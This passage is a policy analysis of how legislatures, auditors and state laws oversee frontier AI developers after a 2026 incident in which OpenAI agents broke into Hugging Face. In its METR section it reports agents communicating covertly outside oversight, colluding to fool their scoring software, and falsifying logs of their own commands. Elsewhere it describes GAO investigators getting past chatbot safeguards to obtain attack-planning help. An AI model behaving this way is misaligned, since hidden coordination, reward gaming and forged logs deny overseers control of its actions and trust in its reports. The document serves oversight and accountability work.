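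Question 18 was about other incidents. Independent researchers partly answered it by finding nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal wrote that the researchers believed OpenAI had known by June and had acted to cut off access. He asked why the company had not disclosed this.

The four questions about the safety function have been answered less well. On warnings, Not For Private Gain's timeline records advice from the responders on June 27, which shows that some staff had noticed a problem but not whether anyone argued for stopping the tests. OpenAI's published procedure sets out who is supposed to classify models, but that does not prove who classified an unreleased prototype. A month later, Blumenthal was still asking when the board's committee had been told, so the public report evidently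 had not satisfied him on that point. By August, the company was rewriting the framework that it was accused, in question 22, of not following.

### New York's subpoenas

The New York City Council had more success getting companies to attend. Between September 15 and 17, its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the company formed when SpaceX merged with xAI) to testify under oath about AI safety on October 5. According to *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI* (Stan, 2026), Meta agreed, but Google and Anthropic had declined by the deadline of Friday, September 25. Menin then authorised subpoenas, effective from 9 a.m. on Monday, for the four companies that had not agreed. OpenAI and Google accepted the invitation on Sunday, and Anthropic accepted late that night. SpaceXAI did not answer, so Menin subpoenaed it.

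Anthropic's first refusal is a little surprising, because Amodei had publicly called for slower development and more independent evaluation less than two weeks before. It is evidence that a company may support oversight in general and still avoid a particular hearing if it can. The weekend's events are also the clearest sign so far that these companies respond to the threat of compulsion. Three of them changed their position within about two days, even though the council would have needed a state court to enforce its subpoenas.

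Recently departed employees and company witnesses appeared at the hearing, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The council had described it beforehand as the first public testimony under oath from major AI firms since the incidents became known. Its stated purpose was to decide whether New Yorkers needed new laws, and it brought together all 51 council members. A hearing of that kind can put a company's general position on the record, but it is not well suited to working out who overruled whom in San Francisco, which would take documents and long interviews with a few people.

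### Notice within 48 hours

On October 29, Democratic leaders of the House committees that deal with AI wrote to five frontier developers, asking them to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. They also wanted to hear about cases of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, announced the request in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

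The earlier letters asked about incidents that were already public. This one asked for ongoing information, which Congress would not receive under the White House's plans for incident reporting, since they so far mention only federal officials. But the request was voluntary, and no company appears to have publicly accepted it. The signers were in the minority and could not subpoena anyone, although their party takes control of both chambers on January 3, 2027.

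Even a company that agreed could send very little, because it can only report what its staff notice and decide to call an incident. Anthropic failed to detect its models' attacks for months, as Casar's office pointed out in a letter asking the Speaker for hearings. OpenAI's responders noticed something on June 27. Under the 48-hour rule, Congress would have heard by June 29, eight days before the company resumed the tests that led to the break-in, but only if the responders had classed what they saw as a reportable incident. A legislature that wants early warning should say which observations count as reportable, including suspicious activity that staff have not yet explained.

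### What METR saw

The most detailed outside account of the OpenAI breach came from researchers, not a legislature. Two people from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

They found that more than 1,200 agents, which should each have been working alone, had discovered a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They shared what they had learned and ran experiments for one another, mostly to fool the software that scored their performance. The accounts that Ogles, Ramirez and Casar used in July and August included none of this, and mostly describe one agent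 or a combination of models.

The researchers also found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. Casar's letter asked OpenAI to publish the logs. Although METR described the falsification as small-scale, a committee that received the logs could not assume they were accurate, and would need experts who could recognise a forged entry.

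OpenAI controlled what the researchers could examine. They looked mainly at July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Hawley objected that they could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that the company had dictated the terms. He asked OpenAI whether it had refused any of the researchers' requests.

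The most serious gap for a legislature interested in safety teams is that METR did not review how OpenAI had investigated the incident or determine when the company learned what the agents were doing. The researchers could explain the agents' behaviour in detail without establishing whether safety staff had raised the alarm, who heard it, or what managers decided. Their access was better than any Congress is known to have had, but it did not extend to the people supervising the models.

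A committee with a subpoena, by contrast, could demand the records for the whole period from May, including messages between staff and managers, but few committees have anyone who could make sense of 70,000 messages between AI agents. The obvious solution is for the committee to hire researchers like METR's, so that the committee, not the company, sets their terms.

### Testing without permission

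GAO, Congress's auditor, has tested chatbots without asking their developers for access. In the spring of 2026, its investigators covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to a scenario about the electrical grid. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the audit while her party was in the minority.

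Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them every time and obtained usable information from each platform within 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The details were not new, and many are available online. GAO was concerned that work that might have taken weeks or months had taken hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

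The companies replied in writing, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare platforms, and that the results reflected a single point in time. GAO released the report on November 18, more than five months after the tests, and by then OpenAI had a new flagship model. GAO also withheld the methods its investigators had used and did not say which platform had produced which plan. That was sensible, but the public therefore cannot check whether a company has fixed its particular weakness.

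Even so, GAO had produced new evidence for a senator who could not issue a subpoena, without relying on voluntary company disclosures. The method works only on products the public can use. It would not have detected the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI, and it cannot show whether a safety team warned about a weakness before release.

### Where the facts came from

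Some of the facts Congress was asking about came from outside OpenAI, although The Next Web argued in August that all of them had come from a blog post by the company responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed its breach before OpenAI did. Of the five sources in the footnotes to Casar's letter to OpenAI, two are OpenAI's own pages, one is Hugging Face's, and two are news reports. Two of the letter's more alarming questions, on disconnected monitoring systems and on notes that an agent had left for other agents, were based on Reuters' reporting. None of the six footnotes in Blumenthal's September letter leads to OpenAI's website. They cite METR, The New York Times, the researchers who found the German site, an online discussion and two posts on X.

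Legislators mostly asked about things that were already public, and little new information is known to have come out because they asked. Some members saw this themselves. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that on September 15 ten House members from both parties told their leaders that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was then about to begin a recess that would last through the November elections, and that the Speaker sent members home a day early.

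The table compares the main attempts. METR's investigation was not a legislative request, but it is a useful standard for the others.

| Request | Compulsory? | What it is known to have produced | Anything on the safety function's authority or resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foushee letter to Kolter and King, June 4 | No | No public reply known | No, and it did not ask |
| Ogles–Ramirez briefing request, July 31 | No | Unclear; a briefing would have been private | Unclear |
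| Casar letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, August 10 | No | No public reply known; other sources answer some questions | Very little |
| Blumenthal letter, September 9 | No | No public reply known | It asked directly about authority, but not resources |
| Hawley letter, September 9 | No | OpenAI pointed to its published report | Nothing public |
| New York City Council hearing, October 5 | SpaceXAI subpoenaed; three others agreed under threat | Testimony from companies and former employees | Unclear |
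| 48-hour notice request, October 29 | No | No public commitment known | No; it concerns incidents |
| GAO's covert tests, published November 18 | The companies' consent was not needed | New evidence that safeguards could be bypassed | No |
| METR's investigation, published August 26 | No; OpenAI agreed to it | Detailed findings on the agents' behaviour | No; outside its scope |

Letters could still be useful despite the weak results. Committees may hold some replies that they have not published, and an unanswered letter helps to justify a later subpoena. Letters may also have influenced what OpenAI put in its report, though there is no evidence either way.

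Congress has learned more from Nvidia. House committees interviewed Jensen Huang in private on December 1 and learned of his deleted messages and the White House's advice on his testimony. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Both parties wanted answers from Huang, and his interviewers could ask follow-up questions when he was evasive, which is not possible in a letter. Congress is not known to have questioned Kolter or the head of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in this way.

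Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and has said that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks. She could start with her GAO report and ask each of the four companies who approved the safeguards that the investigators got past, and whether anyone on the safety staff advised against approving them.

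## Which reports and audits does the law require, and do they reach legislators?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Most of the detail goes to state agencies, and legislators are guaranteed only annual summaries with the companies' names removed. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell anyone that it has removed its head of safety.

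### What a legislature needs to know

An early list of what developers should tell governments came from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Most of it concerns the models: training runs, test results, dangerous abilities, accidents and near misses. One entry concerns the organisation. It covers the company's review processes and other internal governance, "including circumstances in which such procedures were not effective or were not adopted". A legislature that wants to judge a safety function needs that entry most, but it would have to ask for more specific things:

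- The safety function's mandate, meaning the written rules on which decisions it takes part in. These show what the staff are supposed to do, but they can look impressive at a company with three testers.
- The reporting line, meaning who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of safety. An organisation chart gives only the formal answer. A chief executive may deal directly with a tester who appears to work for someone else.
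- Staff and compute. A committee needs to know what the safety staff actually used as well as what managers promised them, because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got its promised share.
- Access to models, including which version the testers received, how long they had it, and whether they could test it with the safeguards off. A company can truthfully say its staff tested a model if they had an early version for three days.
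- The power to delay a release, a training run or a dangerous test. If nobody has ever used this power, managers may have fixed every problem in time, or the staff may have been afraid to use it.
- Overruled recommendations, with their drafts. As noted above, a low number can mean that staff have stopped objecting.
- Departures and transfers, with dates and reasons. Several in one month are a warning sign, though some people just leave for more money.
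- Incidents and near misses, and when staff first noticed each one. A company that reports many of them may simply be better at noticing.

Kolt and colleagues also wanted the recipients of such information to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learned, and stay impartial. Legislatures usually have limited technical expertise, and their impartiality varies. The American recipients that the paper suggested were all agencies or White House offices, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Council. The states have also mostly chosen executive bodies to receive this information.

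### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of them must publish and follow a framework that describes how the company approaches ten subjects. These include reviewing its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff follow the framework. The law does not prescribe those practices, so companies with powerful safety committees and companies with purely advisory ones could both comply.

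When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This is probably the most useful part of the law for anyone watching for a change of control. If new managers weaken a written commitment, they have to publicly explain why, and legislators can read the explanation at the same time as everyone else.

The confidential reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

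The law defines such an incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only when someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

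It is doubtful that the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI safety failure of 2026, fits any of these definitions of a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The part about deception might apply, because METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions during a test of cyber skills, not of honesty. But OpenAI could reply that the falsification was small and did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

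The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general "may" send the Legislature incident reports and reports from safety employees who use the law's protections. The law does not list the quarterly summaries among the documents they may send, and the office must allow only staff with a specific need to know to see them. Legislators therefore have no stated way to get the summaries, which are the state's most regular source on what happens inside a developer between releases.

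The law guarantees the Legislature two annual reports, starting on January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services writes one about critical safety incidents, and the attorney general writes one about reports from employees. Both must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If the first report counted six incidents, a legislator might not be able to tell whether six companies had one each or all six happened at a company that had just dismissed its safety staff.

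A committee can still ask for more. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, but that law governs requests from the public, and the AI statute lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature. A developer that redacts a document it publishes must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence may still exist if a committee asks for it later.

Two other provisions could reduce what California learns. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter. That standard can be federal guidance, and it need not require developers to report to California. If the office accepted the federal process that Emil Michael is designing, developers could report incidents only to Washington, and the state's annual count would omit them. The law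 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract that forbade a company to describe certain tests might therefore override a state reporting duty, and state legislators might never see the contract.

California's law does not require audits, although an earlier version did. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, when the new profession of AI auditor might have grown large enough to do them. The final law requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and, when they release a model, to disclose how far those assessors were involved.

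### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's law, including the size thresholds and the definition of a critical safety incident.

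New York's law is stricter than California's in several places. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A developer that follows an approved federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report at the same time, so the state would still learn of incidents, whereas California might not.

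The office can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The act does not specify whether a legislative committee counts as one. Legislators will get an annual report from January 1, 2028, a year later than in California. It must contain anonymised totals, any recommended changes to the law, and whatever else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Under that last category, the office could report, for example, that safety staff have been leaving the industry's largest companies.

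The report goes to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, and to the chairs and senior minority members of two technology committees. This small provision is a good one because the minority party will not have to ask the majority for the report.

New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

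OpenAI is private, so the 5% threshold applies and its nonprofit, with about 26% of the business, should be on the list. If the company sells shares to the public, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the nonprofit could drop off the list without having sold anything. Anthropic is already public, and its founders' company has 50.1% of general votes through a single share. The act does not define an "interest", so Anthropic could argue that a share with many votes but little economic value is not a 50% interest. The statement therefore records changes of ownership much better than changes of control.

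A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but it has no duty to send the statements to legislators.

### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

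The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor each year who has experience in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosures, and explains any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out.

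Those few words come closer than anything else in the three state laws to requiring an opinion on whether the safety staff have real authority. A conscientious auditor would ask how often managers overruled the head of safety, whether that person could delay a release, and whether anyone had replaced them during the year, but a less careful auditor could just confirm that the company had appointed someone with a suitable title. The law requires the auditor to describe its methods and what it reviewed, which should help readers judge how thorough the audit was.

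The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against leaks of dangerous information, but they make it harder for the auditor to defend its findings if the developer later disputes them.

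Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators can read the published copy like anyone else. State officials can request access to the report, but only with the redactions the law permits. The developer decides what to redact, but the law limits the grounds and requires it to describe the reason for each redaction. The General Assembly, Illinois's legislature, gets its own annual report from January 1, 2029, again with anonymised totals. Officials may also send it individual incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours.

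Illinois has copied New York's ownership disclosure, including the 50% threshold for public companies, but requires renewal every year. It is also stricter about federal substitutes, letting a federal regime replace its own only if the federal one requires equivalent independent audits.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice, which is more detailed than any of the American laws.

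Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The developer also normally submits a report on a model's risks before putting that model on the market. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers that sign the code also commit to making clear who is responsible for overseeing risk, and to giving those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The American laws don't address the resources of safety staff.

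These commitments cover more of the list above than any state law does. But the documents go to the AI Office rather than the European Parliament, and developers have to publish summarised versions only where needed to deal with the risks. The Act provides for the Commission to send Parliament periodic reviews of how the law is working. A member of the European Parliament who wants to know whether a particular company has cut its safety staff would have to ask the Commission, and could not expect to receive the company's confidential file.

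### Where the laws leave gaps

The table compares the four regimes on the eight items. "Only if described" means that a developer discloses the item only if it chooses to include it in its framework.

| Item | California | New York | Illinois (from 2028) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Framework describes governance practices | Same, in detail | Same, and an auditor checks | Framework goes to the AI Office |
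| Reporting line | Only if described | Only if described | Auditor assesses the authority of senior staff | Developer must define who is responsible |
| Staff and compute | No | No | Only if the auditor examines them | Commitment to adequate resources |
| Access to models | Only if described | Only if described | Only if the auditor examines it | Mostly rules for outside evaluators |
| Power to delay | Only if described | Only if described | Auditor may assess it | Only if described |
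| Overruled recommendations | No | No | Only if the auditor reports them | No specific duty |
| Departures | No | No | No | No specific duty |
| Incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| What the legislature is sure to get | Two anonymised reports a year from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | Annual report from 2029 | The Commission's reviews of the Act |

The laws' requirements are strongest for incidents and weakest for the staff who are supposed to prevent them. A company could halve its testing staff, move the remaining testers into product teams and ignore all their recommendations for a year. It might have nothing to report in California or New York unless its framework had promised otherwise.

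Replacing the head of safety would not usually trigger a notice either. Appointing a more obedient person to the same post would leave the framework unchanged. If the framework creates the post and the company abolishes it, that is probably a material change, which the company must publish and justify within 30 days. The company might also have to update its New York or Illinois disclosure statement if the head of safety is one of the three contacts named there, but the states do not publish the contacts.

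New York could close this gap without a new statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the state's office can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule could require notice within, say, five business days when a developer dismisses, replaces or reassigns the person in charge of safety, or changes whom that person reports to. The developer would not need to give a reason in public, because legislators would only need to know that there was something to ask about.

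Companies would object that people change jobs for private reasons, and that a notice could make an ordinary resignation look like a scandal. This objection is fair for junior staff but weaker for senior staff who help decide whether a dangerous model is safe. Public companies already have to announce the departure of their top officers.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Much of this system depends on the developers' own frameworks, because the state laws penalise a company for breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve frameworks is the best evidence of how much those rules contain.

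The researchers turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored every framework on every criterion, and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, had a median score of 20%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 75% on governance and 54% overall. The gap between the typical company and the best available practice was wider for governance than for any other group. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow good governance from older industries, whereas some of the science of measuring AI risk does not exist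 yet. If that is right, companies have less excuse for low scores on governance than on the other groups.

The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a similar role. So at most of these companies, dismissing the person in charge of risk would not have contradicted the framework.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. The scoring also involved judgement, and it gave credit for including a commitment, regardless of its quality. Several developers have revised their frameworks since the scoring.

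Fining developers for breaking their own rules gives their lawyers a reason to make the rules vaguer, which makes the study's findings more worrying. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a promise to pause, but a company that promises only to consider pausing can hardly break its promise. The study found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification. California's 30-day rule should at least make companies write one, though the law doesn't require it to be convincing.

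### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit the developer's influence, the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, prohibits fees that depend on the result, and requires the auditor to disclose any conflicts of interest. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the developer can switch auditors without explaining why. The White House Accord also lets the company choose its auditor, but has none of these legal safeguards.

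An auditor's independence would also matter more after a change of control, because new managers could replace an auditor who criticizes the company as easily as a head of safety who does. A legislature could make replacing the auditor harder by requiring the company to disclose when it changes auditors, and by letting the outgoing auditor tell the state about any disagreement.

It would be better for the state to choose the auditor and the companies to pay. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The state could use a similar levy to hire auditors, who would report to an agency and the legislature at the same time. The drawback is that an auditor chosen by an agency that answers to the governor might go easy on a company the governor likes, so the legislature would want some say in the appointment.

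California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Unlike Illinois's auditors, those bodies would have reported to the Legislature every year. But developers could have chosen their certifier, which would have given certifiers a reason to set easy terms to attract customers. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. A register could help exclude incompetent or compromised auditors, but it would not require companies to hire an auditor.

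Embedded evaluators could see more than auditors who visit once a year. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who stayed for a year might also see a recommendation change between first draft and final version, which almost nobody outside a company can do now. Anthropic has told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators, but no state law requires a developer to let one in, so the company can decide who comes, what they see and how long they stay.

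The longer evaluators stay, however, the more they depend on the company's goodwill. They work beside its staff and may hope to be invited back. The terms of their access also matter. When METR visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, the scope of its visit excluded how the company had handled the incident. To rely on embedded evaluators, a legislature would need them to have a fixed term that managers could not cut short, a right to speak to the safety staff in private, and permission to send a committee the same report they send the board.

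### Models that never leave the building

The quarterly summaries that developers send to the states concern models used inside the company. They could be very valuable, because the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, California's law does not specify what developers should disclose about internal use. The European code is a little more specific. It calls for information on how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development and oversight of other models.

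Their proposal would fill this gap with a standard set of questions. It applies to any model that does privileged work for the developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining important computer systems, even if the public can use the same model. The questions include:

- What share of the company's internal computing goes to these models?
- Do they typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
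- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Have staff tested whether the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?
- Which uses are forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access?

The company would also report certain test scores at every major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

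Developers have reason to resist, because the answers could reveal business strategy, help an attacker get around the safeguards, or push competitors to automate their own research faster. The authors think that summaries and confidential channels can address most of these risks. They admit that a developer could still be embarrassed if a regulator finds its practices alarming, but argue that it is better off finding out early.

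That seems right, and it would have been good to ask OpenAI in June 2026 how long models run unsupervised. But the proposal mostly covers what the models do and how the company controls them. It would be much more useful for judging a safety function if it also asked how many people check the monitoring alerts and which of them can shut a model down without asking a manager. Other researchers cited in the paper have proposed outside oversight bodies and more incident reporting, and those bodies would need the same answers.

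None of this would reach legislators under current laws. California could fix that by adding the summaries to the list of documents that officials may send to the Legislature, with secure handling for the technical details.

### What Congress would receive

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year before they each questioned OpenAI about the break-in. The bill would create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and any that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year.

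The bill is much tougher on developers than the state laws are, but it would give Congress the department's recommendations, not the underlying reports. The president can dismiss the energy secretary at will, so the secretary could leave out an embarrassing test result from a company that the White House favoured. If both chambers do not pass the bill before January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

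A new version could follow New York's example and require every report to go to the chair and senior minority member of each relevant committee. It could also give those committees each company's results by name, in a classified annex where necessary, because anonymised totals cannot show whether one developer's safety work declined after new managers took over.

Who receives the reports matters especially in a federal law, because it might override state laws. California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced the state reports with reports that went only to a federal agency, California's legislators could lose their anonymised totals without members of Congress gaining any reports.

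## Can safety staff speak to legislators directly?

Safety staff at an AI developer can speak to legislators directly, but whether the company can then fire or sue them depends on where they work, whom they told and, above all, whether the company had broken a law. Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model is often legal, so staff who report such a release may not be protected.

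### Why a change of control matters to a witness

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to disclose how often managers overrule its safety staff, and Illinois's auditors won't start work until 2028. For now, if a legislature hears about an overruled warning at all, it will probably hear from someone involved. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025) that employees know about dangerous practices first-hand.

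A tester who has worked under both the old and the new managers is a particularly good source. She might know that a test that used to get three weeks now gets four days, or that the head of safety no longer attends release meetings, even if nobody wrote either decision down. But the new managers can punish her more easily. The people who valued her work may have left, and if the company is already cutting staff, her dismissal will look like part of the layoffs. If only five people knew what she disclosed, hiding her name won't protect her much.

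Congress may also get less information from the companies themselves. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, requires federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests that concern their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. Contractors must withhold whatever officials decide is privileged, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that they must also coordinate their answers with the administration and can lose their contracts if they don't. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is.

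The order probably doesn't cover questions about a model's public release, but it would cover questions about changes the Pentagon had requested to a model, where a committee most needs a second source. The order imposes duties on companies, not on employees who come forward on their own. Still, a developer that could lose a government contract over an answer to Congress has one more reason to keep its staff quiet.

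### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused, and signing barred them from disclosing that the promise existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

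OpenAI backed down within days. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It removed the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. In June it stopped treating former employees less favourably than current ones when they wanted to sell shares.

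That month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wanted AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism of risks, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and they did not name legislators among the people staff should be able to warn.

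William Saunders, a signatory who had worked on Superalignment, went to legislators anyway. He told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. His claim was alarming and specific, but the public had little evidence for it beyond his word.

A month earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had written to Sam Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers. They cited a report that an unreleased version of GPT-4 had been tested in India, through Microsoft's search engine, before a safety board approved it. They asked how OpenAI followed up on reports to its new employee hotline, and what protected the company from Altman's financial conflicts of interest. They also requested a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols.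 Because they were asking for cases rather than policies, this was a better question than most of those Congress put to OpenAI two years later, but OpenAI had no duty to answer it. In October 2024 the company published its policy on raising concerns.

OpenAI's managers made these changes voluntarily, so later managers could undo many of them. Confidentiality agreements also remain common. Senator Grassley's office says that alleged restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from going to Congress.

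Dismissal is harder to deal with than a contract because an employer can nearly always give another reason for it. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A court could examine the evidence, but she would first need a statute that protected what she had said.

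### What California's law protects

The whistleblower section of California's frontier AI law, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since January 1, 2026, is strict with companies but covers few people. The California Legislature defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This includes testers and incident responders, but probably not an engineer who allocates computing power and knows that the testers' share has halved. The section doesn't mention former employees or contractors, so it may not protect anyone at Irregular, the company that ran the tests behind the summer's break-ins.

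The definition could also exclude staff after a reorganisation. If managers move a tester into a product team, she may no longer be "responsible" for these risks by the time she speaks. She could argue that the job she held when she learned the information should count, but the text doesn't settle this.

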